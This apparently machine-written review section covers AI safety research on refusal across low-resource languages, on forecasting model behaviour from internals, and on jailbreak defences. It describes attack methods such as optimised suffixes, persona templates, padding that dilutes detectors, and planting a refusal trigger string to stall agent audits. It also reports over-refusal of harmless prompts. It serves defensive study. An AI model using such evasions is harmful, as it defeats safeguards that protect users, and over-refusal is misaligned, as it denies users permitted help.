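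### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language in that study with very little training data by usual standards. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the tests on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages. The resource class in the table is a published rating from 0 to 5 of how much data exists for a language:

| Language | Resource class | Complied with harmful requests | After adding the English direction | Separation score |
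|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | – | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

Compliance tracks a language's resource class more closely than its number of speakers. Yoruba has about 47 million native speakers and Belarusian about 5 million, but the model refuses far more often in Belarusian. In this model, unlike in Llama-3.1-8B, the separation score also roughly tracks compliance.

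The Belarusian refusal direction was close to the English one and worked well in other languages. The directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect in any language, including their own. At the layer where the English direction worked best, the Bashkir direction was almost at a right angle to it. The Bashkir direction was closer to the English one at later layers, and the Tajik direction was closest to it at earlier layers. Both languages therefore seem to have a refusal signal, but at different layers from the one the English-based method uses.

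Wang and colleagues' result holds for languages in which refusal already works fairly well, but Ivanova's shows that it doesn't extend to all other languages. Her evidence comes from a single model and machine translations. She checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and is least confident in the Bashkir ones. She also counts every reply that isn't a refusal as compliance, even if it is useless. In Belarusian, the model complied with about 24% of requests, but a separate measure of successful attacks gave only 16%. The compliance rates may therefore overstate the danger in Bashkir and Tajik.

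### How much of the failure lies in the trigger condition

Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 1%. Refusal works in Belarusian once the signal is present, so nearly all the failures happen because the trigger doesn't fire.

In Bashkir and Tajik, the same addition cut compliance by about 53%. Wang and colleagues got a similar result for Yoruba in Gemma-2-9B, where compliance fell by about 52%, from 58% to 28%. So the model could refuse in roughly half of these failures once the signal was strong enough.

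The other half could have several causes. The action may not work properly in these languages, or the researchers may have added the signal at the wrong layer, which is plausible given where the Bashkir and Tajik signals appear. The addition may also have been too small. In the two-dimensional example, a request that starts with a score of −2 reaches only 3 after the addition, so the model still answers it. Only the first of these causes is a failure of the action. But a large enough addition might produce a refusal even when the action is damaged, so the trigger condition's share could be less than half.

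Varying the strength and the layer would help separate these explanations. If refusals in Bashkir levelled off well below the English rate at every setting, the problem would be in the action. Running the same test on harmless Bashkir requests would show whether the model can refuse in Bashkir without a harm signal from the request.

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, offer evidence that refusal fails mainly because of its trigger condition. They studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 18 languages, using harmful requests paired with harmless ones of similar structure. Except in the languages with the least data, a simple classifier could usually distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the model's activations, even in languages where the model often complied with the harmful ones. The information was present but had too small a component along the refusal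 direction to trigger a refusal. In some of the languages with the least data, such as Yoruba and Zulu, the classifier did little better than chance in the late layers, so the harm signal itself seems to have been lost.

Ifebi and colleagues found no case in which an adequate harm signal arrived and the refusal signal was then suppressed, and they conclude that the refusal mechanism is intact. But they measured the refusal signal along an English direction, which could miss a signal that appears at a different layer, as it does in Bashkir. They also compared activations without supplying the missing harm signal to check whether the model then refuses. Their analysis is good evidence that the trigger condition isn't met, but weaker evidence that the model would refuse if it were.

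Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. In the middle of the network, the harm directions for Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam had a cosine of about 0.9 with the English one. The changes that produced a refusal came mostly in the late layers and were almost at a right angle to the harm direction.

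The late layers also depended more on the language. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, called experts. In the middle layers, many of the experts most associated with harm were the same in English and the Indian languages. By the last layer, the overlap was no greater than chance. Kompella and Mahajan argue that the model recognises harm in every language, and that the failure occurs later, in turning that recognition into a refusal.

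Two of their experiments test this by trying to restore refusals. In the first, they added the harm direction in a middle layer. When they did this for a single step, the effect faded within about two layers. When they repeated it for every token the model generated, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered (a small sample, with a 95% interval of 50% to 78%), but only 4% of harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size restored about 13% of refusals.

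This result supports the trigger explanation as much as the paper's own. A cosine of 0.9 means the harm signals point in nearly the same direction, but they can still differ in strength, and the English signal was about 1.5 to 1.7 times as large as the others. If strengthening the signal restores most refusals, it was probably too weak to trigger them before.

The second experiment is better evidence of a problem in the action. Kompella and Mahajan found that attention in the last layer reduced refusals. When they halved its output, the model refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and wrongly refused only 1 of 35 harmless ones, while a measure of its prediction error on ordinary text rose by 9%. The last layer comes long after the model has detected the harm, so at least some refusals must have failed late in the process. They also found that late attention reduced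 refusals in a second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, but changing the late layers there restored refusals only partially.

The trigger condition therefore explains nearly all the failures in Belarusian and probably at least half of those in Bashkir and Tajik. The clearest evidence of a faulty action comes from a single model and a different set of languages. If a model has lost the harm signal in a language, it probably needs more training in that language. If the signal is present but too weak, strengthening it may be enough, provided the method singles out harmful requests. Adding the ordinary refusal direction to every request makes models refuse harmless ones too.

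## Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs from a model's internals

In most experiments so far, researchers examined a mechanism while the model was processing the unfamiliar input. Developers would rather predict what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs by studying it on ordinary ones. The power law for many-shot attacks allows such a forecast, but it extrapolates from the model's outputs, not its internals.

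Forecasting also tests whether researchers have understood a mechanism. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a translation model whose training text mentions no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that is active for the male doctors could represent their profession or their gender, and no training example can show which. Researchers can find out only by using text that mentions a female doctor or a man with another job.

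### Two rules that agree on all the training data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built this ambiguity into a task on purpose. They trained 270 small transformers, which have the same basic architecture as language models, to label strings of brackets True or False. In half of the training strings, the brackets were properly nested and the label was True. In the other half, the numbers of opening and closing brackets differed and the label was False. A model could use several rules:

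- **Equal count.** The string is True if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- **Proper nesting.** The string is True if the counts are equal and, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones.
- **First symbol.** The string is True if it starts with an opening bracket.

The equal-count rule and the proper-nesting rule give the same answer on every training string. To tell them apart, Li and colleagues used 1,000 strings with equal counts but faulty nesting, a combination that never occurred in training. In the table, the balance after each symbol is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets.

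| String | In training? | Balance | Equal count | Proper nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Yes | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | True |
| `(()(` | Yes | 1, 2, 1, 2 | False | False | True |
| `))()` | Yes | −1, −2, −1, −2 | False | False | False |
| `)(` | No | −1, 0 | True | False | False |
| `())(` | No | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | True |

In "())(", the balance drops to −1 at the third symbol, which closes a bracket that was never opened. The answers to the last two strings are enough to tell the three rules apart.

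Every model correctly labelled at least 99% of new strings of the familiar kind. On the unfamiliar strings, the researchers scored each model by how often it answered False. A model that checks for proper nesting therefore scores 100%, one that checks for equal counts scores 0%, and one that checks the first symbol scores about 55%, because about 55% of these strings start with a closing bracket.

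Of the 270 models, 66 scored exactly 0% and 18 followed the first symbol. Another 28 scored at least 90%, but only three nested perfectly. Li and colleagues conclude that models tend to adopt one rule or another rather than a blend. This describes the one-layer models well, but the three-layer models varied widely. Only 53% of all the models scored below 20% or above 80%.

Changing only the random starting values or the order of the training data could shift a model's score on unfamiliar strings by more than 90 percentage points. Two models with nearly perfect accuracy on familiar strings could therefore give opposite answers to most of the unfamiliar ones.

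### Attention patterns as a forecast

The models give their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues looked at where each head attends from that marker. In the string "())(", only the third position has a negative balance. If a head gives the four brackets 10%, 12%, 60% and 8% of its attention, a cut-off of 20% separates that position from the others, so the head tracks nesting on this string. A head with shares of 30%, 28%, 2% and 30% also tracks nesting, although it attends least to the third position. The researchers call a head hierarchical if it tracks nesting on at least 80% of the strings that contain both negative and non-negative positions.

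Among the two- and three-layer models, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on familiar strings scored above 50% on unfamiliar ones. Of all the models that scored above 50%, 68% had such a head. One-layer models had no hierarchical heads and never learned nesting. The 96% is weaker evidence than it looks, because two-layer models tended towards nesting anyway.

Li and colleagues also tested forecasts on held-out models. The table gives the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Guessing would score 0.5. The training settings are the number of layers and heads and the amount of weight decay.

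| Basis of the forecast | Settings seen before | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A developer who has trained many models with the same settings can predict behaviour better from the settings than from the internals. The internals become useful when the settings are new. But general statistics, such as the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, predicted behaviour as well as the hierarchical heads did, so the forecast doesn't depend on understanding what the heads compute.

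Heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings also did so on unfamiliar ones 77% of the time. This figure overstates how stable the heads are, because a head still counts as tracking nesting if it does the opposite of what its behaviour on familiar strings implied. Most of the heads were "sign-matching" heads, which favour faulty positions if the whole string ends with a negative balance and sound positions otherwise. The unfamiliar strings all end with a balance of zero, so these heads should favour sound positions, but a quarter of them consistently favoured faulty ones.

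### A leftover rule with no visible effect

The first-symbol rule would label only 75% of familiar strings correctly, because half of the False strings start with an opening bracket. But the 18 models that followed this rule on unfamiliar strings were at least 99% accurate on familiar ones, so they must have had another procedure that corrected the rule's mistakes there.

Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is a "vestigial circuit" left over from early training. All 18 models had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Every one-layer model trained with weight decay ended up with the equal-count rule instead. Many of the one-layer models that ended up with that rule had earlier gone through a phase in which they scored about 55%, and saved copies from that phase almost always answered by the first symbol. The evidence is indirect because the researchers did not locate or remove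 the circuit.

An invented scoring rule shows how such a heuristic could stay hidden. Start with 1 if the string opens with "(" and −1 if it opens with ")". Subtract the difference between the two bracket counts, ignoring its sign, and answer True if the result is positive:

| String | First symbol | Difference in counts | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1 | 0 | 1 | True |
| `(()(` | 1 | 2 | −1 | False |
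| `))()` | −1 | 2 | −3 | False |
| `)(` | −1 | 0 | −1 | False |
| `())(` | 1 | 0 | 1 | True |

This rule is right on every familiar string, because all the strings had even length, so unequal counts differ by at least 2. On the unfamiliar strings, the counts are equal, so the first symbol alone determines the output. If the real models work like this, the heuristic is part of the rule they use all the time rather than a disused remnant, and more testing on familiar strings would never reveal it.

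### Ablation results that depend on the input

Li and colleagues then forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens, which erases any pattern that tracks nesting. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by 0.6% on average, while many models' scores on unfamiliar strings changed substantially. The correlation between the two changes was only 0.24.

The researchers suggest that models have backup circuits that compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. A simpler explanation may be that the ablation leaves intact everything a model needs for familiar strings. These strings only require a model to detect whether one kind of bracket is more common, and a head with evenly spread attention can still do that by averaging over the whole string.

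The ablation also made models follow nesting less if they had heads that favoured faulty positions on the unfamiliar strings, but more if they had sign-matching heads. Both kinds of head were more common in models that nested. Li and colleagues conclude that a pattern can predict a behaviour that it suppresses.

But this reversal appeared only when they classified heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When they used behaviour on familiar strings, which is the information available for a forecast, ablating either kind of head tended to reduce nesting. This weakens the case for forecasting from heads that work against the predicted behaviour.

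The weak correlation matters for safety claims based on ablation. Suppose a developer switches off a component, finds that the model still refuses a standard set of harmful requests, and concludes that the component plays no part in refusal. The component could still be essential for refusing requests in a rare language or in garbled text. Conversely, removing a component could eliminate a dangerous behaviour on the test prompts but not on other inputs. A developer therefore has to repeat the ablation on each kind of input that the claim covers. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a chat model's refusal feature, identified on chat-formatted text, failed to generalise to web text.

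The result can also depend on how strictly researchers isolate a circuit. In their copying experiments, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits in two ways. One kept only the connections a search had selected, and the other kept every outgoing connection of the same components. The looser test raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the forecast with 79 models that turn English statements into questions. The models had six layers and about 19 million parameters, and differed essentially only in their random starting values and data order. The training sentences fitted both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves the main clause's auxiliary there. But for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance," the first rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second gives "Does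 my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

In 59 of the 79 models, a head in the first three layers regularly gave more than 20% of its attention to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences. Of these 59, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences, making up 85% of all the models that did. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the rule, so predicting it for every model would be right 67% of the time. Only about 40% of the models without such a head followed the rule, so checking for the head improves the forecast but leaves it far from certain.

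Ablating these heads changed the models' scores on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average and left accuracy on familiar sentences perfect. The heads predicted the rule but, at least under these ablations, neither supported nor suppressed it.

### An illusion for a model that counts characters

Researchers who understand a mechanism well can also find a specific input that will fool the model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute the length of each line.

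Suppose the line limit is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. Adding a space and the word "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51. Attention heads in the first layers estimate the number of characters since the last line break by combining token lengths. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate the space left. The model then compares that space with the length of the word it is about to write. Researchers could change whether the model broke the line by replacing its internal record of 42 characters with the average record for a different count.

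The counting heads normally start counting from the previous line break. On a wider range of text, the researchers found that some of these heads attended to "@@" instead. Records of changes to computer code use "@@" as a delimiter, and there it can make sense to start the count somewhere other than the line break. The researchers predicted that "@@" would also disturb the count in ordinary prose.

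Inserting "@@" into the sentence about aluminum, without changing the length of the line, caused the heads to attend to "@@" as well as the line break. The model no longer reliably predicted a new line, which had a probability of 79% before the insertion. Inserting "@@" also changed the model's answers when it was asked directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text.

As a control, Gurnee and colleagues inserted 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect, and a new line usually remained the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters, such as ">>" and "}}". Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to have a larger effect on the prediction, which supports the proposed explanation.

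Like the first-position detector, the counting mechanism depends on a cue that is usually reliable, but an unusual input can contain the cue in the wrong place. However, the researchers found this weakness by observing the heads on real code, and a study limited to ordinary prose might have missed it.

Earlier forum work on toy models found failures by analysing the weights. The models learned to continue 24-letter sequences that repeated a six-letter block four times. Their weights strongly reduced the predicted probability of any letter following itself, which usually helps, because a random letter matches the one before it only once in 26 times. The models should therefore do worse on blocks such as AABBCC. On these blocks, the average loss was 2.31 for both a one-layer and a two-layer model, compared with 1.24 and 1.40 respectively on random sequences.

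Such blocks belong to the training distribution, but only about one random block in 17,600 is of this kind, so a random test would rarely include one. Analysing the mechanism can therefore reveal rare failures on ordinary inputs as well as failures on unfamiliar ones. On sequences that contained two different blocks, the two-layer model was much more likely to repeat the first block, while the one-layer model was slightly more likely to repeat the second, as their attention patterns suggested.

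### How far the toy results carry

The bracket models have at most about 153,000 parameters. Li and colleagues expect their approach to be harder to apply to larger models, where individual heads matter less and researchers rarely know the candidate rules beforehand. Their forecasts also came from comparing many similar models, whereas a developer of a large model usually has only one.

The toy results do show that models with perfect accuracy on familiar data can have learned very different rules. How often this happens in large models depends partly on their training data. Varied data include more inputs on which two rules give different outputs, so pretraining may rule out many shortcuts. Safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs. For example, the model that came to refuse grade-school maths problems may have learned a rule about style that gave the same outputs as the intended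 rule about harm throughout its safety training.

For larger models, much of the evidence concerns the narrower question of whether the model's answer to a particular unfamiliar prompt is correct. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one task, the model judges whether a price lies between two limits. They first located the part of the activations that carries the comparison. For each new prompt, they copied that part into runs on other prompts and checked whether it had the expected effect. If it did, the model had probably used its normal procedure, and its answer was probably right.

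A simpler method is to train a classifier on all the activations at the last token of the prompt. On familiar prompts, the classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones 95.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the causal method. When prices were in lira instead of dollars, the classifier fell to 62.7% and the causal method only to 85.6%. The causal method did best on eight of the ten kinds of unfamiliar prompt.

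A difference in task could explain the apparent conflict with the bracket experiments, where patterns could predict a rule without supporting it. Li and colleagues forecast which rule a whole model would follow, while Huang and colleagues judged single answers from one model. A pattern that merely accompanies a rule can help forecast the rule and still be a poor guide to single answers.

A model can have the right mechanism and still give a wrong answer. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested 13 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on sums written in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. Failure on sums in words was easier to predict than success. A model almost always failed when it made little use of its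 circuit for digits, and it was right more often, but still often wrong, when it used the circuit heavily.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the model's uncertainty about its next token takes less compute to measure than its use of the circuit. This uncertainty explained about as much of the variation in correctness as circuit use in English, and clearly more in Spanish and Italian. Both papers' methods also need activations from the new prompt, so they could flag a doubtful answer but can't predict the model's behaviour until it receives the prompt.

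Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, tested whether a mechanism would work on words added to a model later. They used real nouns to locate how two Qwen3-VL models, which process both images and text, choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They then added an invented singular noun and its plural to the vocabulary and trained only the two new embeddings. In one version, the only cue to which noun was plural was whether the pictures showed one creature or several.

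Interventions on the mechanism already located also changed the verb the models chose after the invented nouns. Without any intervention, the models chose the right verb more often than chance, though less often than with real nouns. Each training run used only 30 examples, repeated up to 20 times. This is encouraging for repairing glitch tokens, since an existing mechanism can handle a new vocabulary entry once its embedding has had a little suitable training.

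Forecasts for harder tasks are still weak. In the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), competitors predict whether a model that solves an olympiad-level maths problem will also solve altered versions of it. On a sample with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a classifier trained on activations was right 58% of the time, and one based on the model's uncertainty was right 69% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. The organisers scheduled a workshop on the results for December 2026.

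The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is running a contest with the stricter goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights. The contest uses untrained networks with random weights. The task is harder for trained networks, even tiny ones. ARC says that for a 432-parameter network in *AlgZoo*, its collection of small models, matching the accuracy of running the network on random inputs would be "a major research breakthrough".

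## Defences that depend on a trigger, and who else can set it off

If an internal signal still appears on unfamiliar input, developers can build a safeguard on it without predicting the rest of the model's behaviour. The sink-neuron patch suppresses a mechanism that fires in the wrong place, whereas the three defences below work only if a learned signal of harm or refusal persists when an attacker tries to suppress it. These defences can miss an attack or fire on something harmless, and an outsider may try to cause either error.

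### Training several refusal mechanisms

Removing the refusal direction from a chat model's activations is often enough to stop it refusing. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, call such models "fail-open", because the loss of one part leads to unsafe compliance. They train a model in ten rounds so that it keeps refusing when part of the mechanism fails. Each round has three steps:

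1. Search for a direction that controls refusal in the current model.
2. Remove that direction, and all those from earlier rounds, at every layer and position while the model processes harmful prompts.
3. Train the model to refuse anyway, while keeping its predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's.

The removal step replaces each activation h with:

h − Q Qᵀ h

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far. If two rounds have found the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, the activation (3, 4, 2) becomes (0, 0, 2), so the model can refuse only by using the third axis.

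Coalson and Hong tested their defence on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, against six kinds of attack. It cut average attack success from about 28% to 1.6%. The best competing defence cut it to 2.1%, which was not significantly different statistically. However, that defence answered only 77.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 88.5% for Coalson and Hong's. Three of the attacks optimised their prompts against each defended model, which made the test harder.

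The evidence that the mechanisms are redundant comes mainly from Llama3-8B. Three of the ten directions, each added alone, could make the model refuse more than 90% of harmless prompts. Removing all ten raised compliance with plain harmful requests from 0% to only 1%. In a comparison model, trained with only the latest direction removed in each round, compliance rose to 97%.

The 1% figure is weaker evidence about the ten directions than it seems, because the last round trained the model to refuse with those ten removed, so whatever still produces the refusals lies outside them. The last five directions were also barely active on any of the prompts. Removing the other nine directions would better test whether a given direction is a working backup.

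Redundancy helps most when the mechanisms fail independently. Suppose a model has three refusal mechanisms, and each misses 20% of attacks. If the misses are independent, all three miss only 0.8% of attacks. But if the model doesn't recognise 5% of attacks as harmful, all three miss those, so at least 5% of attacks get through. Extra refusal mechanisms might therefore not help in languages such as Yoruba, where the harm signal itself seems to weaken.

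The training data contained plain harmful prompts but none of the six attacks, so the attacks tested the defence on unfamiliar input. The highest remaining success rate was 21.5%, on Gemma2-9B, for an attack that reverses the order of the words in a request. It was at most 3% in the other four models. However, the harmless test prompts came from the same two collections as the training prompts, so they would not reveal a problem like the one in the model that came to refuse grade-school maths.

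### Checking every position for the signal

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, looked for the positions in a prompt where refusal begins. They copied activations from "How to make a bomb?" into a run on "How to make a cake?" and checked whether the model refused the cake question. Copying activations at the harmful word caused refusal from the early layers onwards. At the next token, the effect appeared suddenly in the middle layers. It then weakened and partly recovered at the end of the prompt. The pattern was similar across 40 pairs of prompts.

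An attacker who adds text after a request can't change the activations on the request, because the activations at each position depend only on that position and earlier ones. The added text may suppress refusal at the end of the prompt, but a detector can still find the signal in the request's activations.

The detector that Hu and colleagues built, called SALO, reads the activations in a band of middle layers. It looks for patterns that span three layers and two to five neighbouring tokens, then keeps the strongest match for each pattern anywhere in the prompt. They trained it on about 5,500 prompts after filtering out jailbreaks, and set its threshold so that it flagged 10% of a set of harmless prompts, most of which look harmful. The table gives the percentage of attacks detected by SALO and by a simple linear probe:

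| Model and detector | Plain harmful request | Attacker starts the reply | Optimised suffix | Fluent jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, SALO | 99.0 | 99.4 | 88.3 | 98.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probe | 99.0 | 96.5 | 82.9 | 99.2 |
| Mistral-7B, SALO | 99.0 | 99.4 | 96.5 | 98.8 |
| Mistral-7B, probe | 98.7 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SALO | 98.3 | 98.8 | 85.4 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, probe | 93.4 | 87.3 | 64.2 | 98.8 |

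SALO therefore works on types of attack absent from its training data. It is weakest on optimised suffixes, even though these leave the activations on the request unchanged. The extra misses must come from later positions, where the suffix can still influence the detector's score.

Following the signal from one position to the next adds little to SALO's detection rate. A version that examined each layer and position separately still caught 80% of the suffix attacks on Llama and 98% of the fluent jailbreaks. Averaging over positions instead of keeping the strongest match cut detection of fluent jailbreaks from 100% to zero. Most of the benefit therefore comes from keeping the strongest match, which prevents the rest of the prompt from diluting a strong local signal. SALO learned from prompts labelled harmful or harmless, not refused or answered, so it may be detecting harm rather than an early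 stage of refusal.

In a further test on Qwen, the researchers optimised suffixes against SALO itself. Detection fell from 98.6% to 84.3%, but many of the suffixes that evaded it also garbled the request. Only one of the 70 attacks both evaded detection and produced the requested content, a fake product review. The search ran for only 50 steps and put heavy weight on evasion, so a longer or better balanced search might succeed more often. Hu and colleagues also warn that encoded requests may not produce the signal if the model fails to decode them.

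### A detector that steers the model towards refusal

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, use a linear probe to score the prompt once. If the probe fires, the system adds the refusal direction at several layers throughout the reply. Most of their tests use Falcon-Mamba-7B, which passes information between positions through a running state instead of attention.

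The defence cut the success rate of one common attack, which dictates how the reply begins, from 98% to 5%. The rate fell from 87% to 16.5% for attacks that used a fictional story, and from 81.5% to 30% for those that gave the model a persona. Steering every prompt gave the same attack success rates but made the model refuse 86% of harmless prompts that look harmful. With the detector, the model refused 12% of these prompts, the same as with no defence.

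Returning a fixed refusal message whenever the detector fires worked just as well as steering, so steering itself adds little protection and the safeguard depends mainly on the detector. The results above come from replies of 64 tokens. At 256 tokens, the first attack succeeded 17.5% of the time and only 10.5% of the replies were coherent. No steering strength kept long replies coherent while blocking the attack, a problem that a fixed message avoids.

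At first, the detector responded to the jailbreak template as well as the content of the prompt, and it fired on 78% of harmless prompts in a template. Bosco and Srinivasan added such prompts to the training data as hard negatives, which are harmless examples that the detector tends to get wrong. The false alarm rate fell to 0%, and the detector still caught every harmful prompt in a template. This result covers a kind of disguise that was now in the training data, so a new template could still cause false alarms. In Zamba2-7B, a hybrid of attention and running state, hard negatives fixed the problem at one of two detector locations, but at the other the detector still fired on every disguised harmless prompt.

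An attacker can also bury a harmful request in harmless text. The original detector averaged over the whole prompt, so padding diluted the harm signal much as a long run of repeated tokens dilutes attention to an instruction. It fired on 81% of harmful prompts with four added sentences and only 6% with eight. The researchers then gave high-scoring tokens more weight:

pooled score = Σₜ wₜ sₜ, where wₜ = e^(τsₜ) / Σⱼ e^(τsⱼ)

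Here sₜ is the harm score of token t, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Suppose a request has ten tokens that each score 8, every padding token scores −10, and τ is 1:

| Padding tokens | Plain average | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 10 | −1.0 | 8.0 |
| 90 | −8.2 | 8.0 |
| 990 | −9.8 | 8.0 |

The weighted detector still fired with 256 appended sentences, the largest number tested. Adding a suffix optimised to lower the plain average had cut the original detector's firing rate from 100% to zero, but the weighted detector fired on every prompt with such a suffix.

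Lowering the threshold for the plain average to −18 also kept the detector firing with up to 256 sentences of harmless padding. But the score levelled off near 0, far above that threshold. With that much padding, the average mostly reflects the padding, which might therefore set off the detector without any harmful request. Testing the padding alone would settle this.

The results on unfamiliar inputs are mixed. On a different collection of harmful requests, the defence cut attack success from 93.5% to 5.5%, but the detector flagged 21% of a new, harder set of harmless prompts. In RWKV-6, another model without attention, a well-known persona template reduced detection of harmful prompts from 100% to zero. A separate test used a detector built from 64 labelled prompts and a direction carried over from Llama. It caught 74.2% of harmful prompts in a category missing from the labelled set, with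 5% false alarms.

All three papers take their main harmful requests from English collections. A detector could help in languages where the harm signal is present but too weak to trigger refusal, but it would probably miss the request, as the model does, where the signal itself has faded.

### Anthropic's test string

Starting with the Claude 4 models, Anthropic's service could stop a reply partway through if a classifier detected a possible policy violation. The application received a "refusal" code but no explanation for the user. Anthropic's documentation page *handle streaming refusals* gave developers a special string that would cause a refusal, so they could check that their software handled it properly.

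Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains how outsiders could use the string. Applications often put text from strangers, such as web pages, support tickets, error logs or messages in a shared chat, into a model's context. Anyone who could place the string in that text could make Claude stop. If the application saved the conversation and resent it with the next message, it resent the string too. Anthropic told developers that refusals would continue until they removed or rephrased the offending turn or cleared the history, so one copy of the string could disable a chat indefinitely.

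This could become a security problem in an automated audit. Olejnik points out in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that someone could hide the string in a comment or footer of a document that Claude was supposed to check. Claude would stop before running any checks, and carelessly written software might record the audit as complete. Olejnik recommends removing the string before the text reaches the model and marking any audit that stops this way as incomplete.

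Some site owners used the string to keep Claude out. Aphyr, a blogger trying to reduce spam written by language models, added it to every page of a blog. In informal tests, Claude ignored the string in page headers and ordinary paragraphs and stopped only when it was inside markup for computer code. This may be because software that converts web pages to plain text often alters punctuation in ordinary paragraphs but leaves code unchanged, so a trigger that requires an exact match would survive only in code.

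Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026, and the string no longer causes the refusal.

### What the string can show about learned triggers

Anthropic built this trigger into its service, and the model did not learn it in training, so the case provides no evidence about how easily an outsider could set off a refusal that a model learned. A commenter in the forum thread *blocking claude* compared the trigger to the EICAR file, a harmless file for checking whether antivirus software works.

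It does show what can happen to an application once someone can cause refusals. A refusal in one step can cancel all the later steps, and text saved in a chat history can cause the same refusal again. These consequences depend on how developers build the application, so a learned trigger that fired reliably would also cause them.

Learned triggers are harder to exploit than the fixed string, but also harder to repair. The string was public, and a single test could show whether it worked. A learned refusal depends on wording and context, so an attacker would have to experiment, and Olejnik notes that ordinary safety keywords are less predictable. Developers can filter out one fixed string, but countless passages might set off a learned detector. Fixing a false trigger could require new training data, as it did for the disguised harmless prompts.

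Resistance to padding could make this kind of disruption easier. The weighted detector fires on a harmful request followed by 256 harmless sentences, so it would probably also fire on a long, harmless report with one planted harmful sentence. SALO may have the same weakness, because it keeps the strongest matches from anywhere in the prompt. To measure the risk, researchers could plant harmful sentences in ordinary documents, ask for summaries and count the refusals.

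### The costs of false and missed firing

A missed attack matters less if another safeguard remains. When SALO or the steering detector misses an attack, the model can still refuse on its own. In the model with redundant refusal, one mechanism can fail without harm as long as another works, but if every mechanism misses the attack, the model gives an unsafe answer. When the test string didn't work, the only result was that a developer's test failed or a site owner didn't keep Claude out.

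False firing has a different cost in each design:

- **Redundant refusal.** The model refuses a harmless request. Averaged over the five models, Coalson and Hong found that the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts answered fell from about 92% to 80%. In Llama2-7B, it fell from 72% to 46%.
- **SALO.** The cost depends on what the developer does with a flag. Sending the prompt to a second check costs time and computing power, while blocking it costs the user an answer.
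- **Detector with steering.** A false alarm usually becomes a refusal. On the harder set of harmless prompts, the defence raised refusals from 32.5% to 46.3%, and a fixed message raised them to 47.5%.
- **Test string.** One unwanted firing could halt a whole application and keep halting it until someone cleared the history.

Developers can get a model to answer more harmless prompts if they accept more successful attacks. On Gemma2-2B, Coalson and Hong varied the weight that training gave to harmless prompts. With no weight, the model answered only 40.8% of harmless prompts, and attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time. With the highest weight they tried, it answered 94.5%, and attacks still succeeded only 1.8% of the time.

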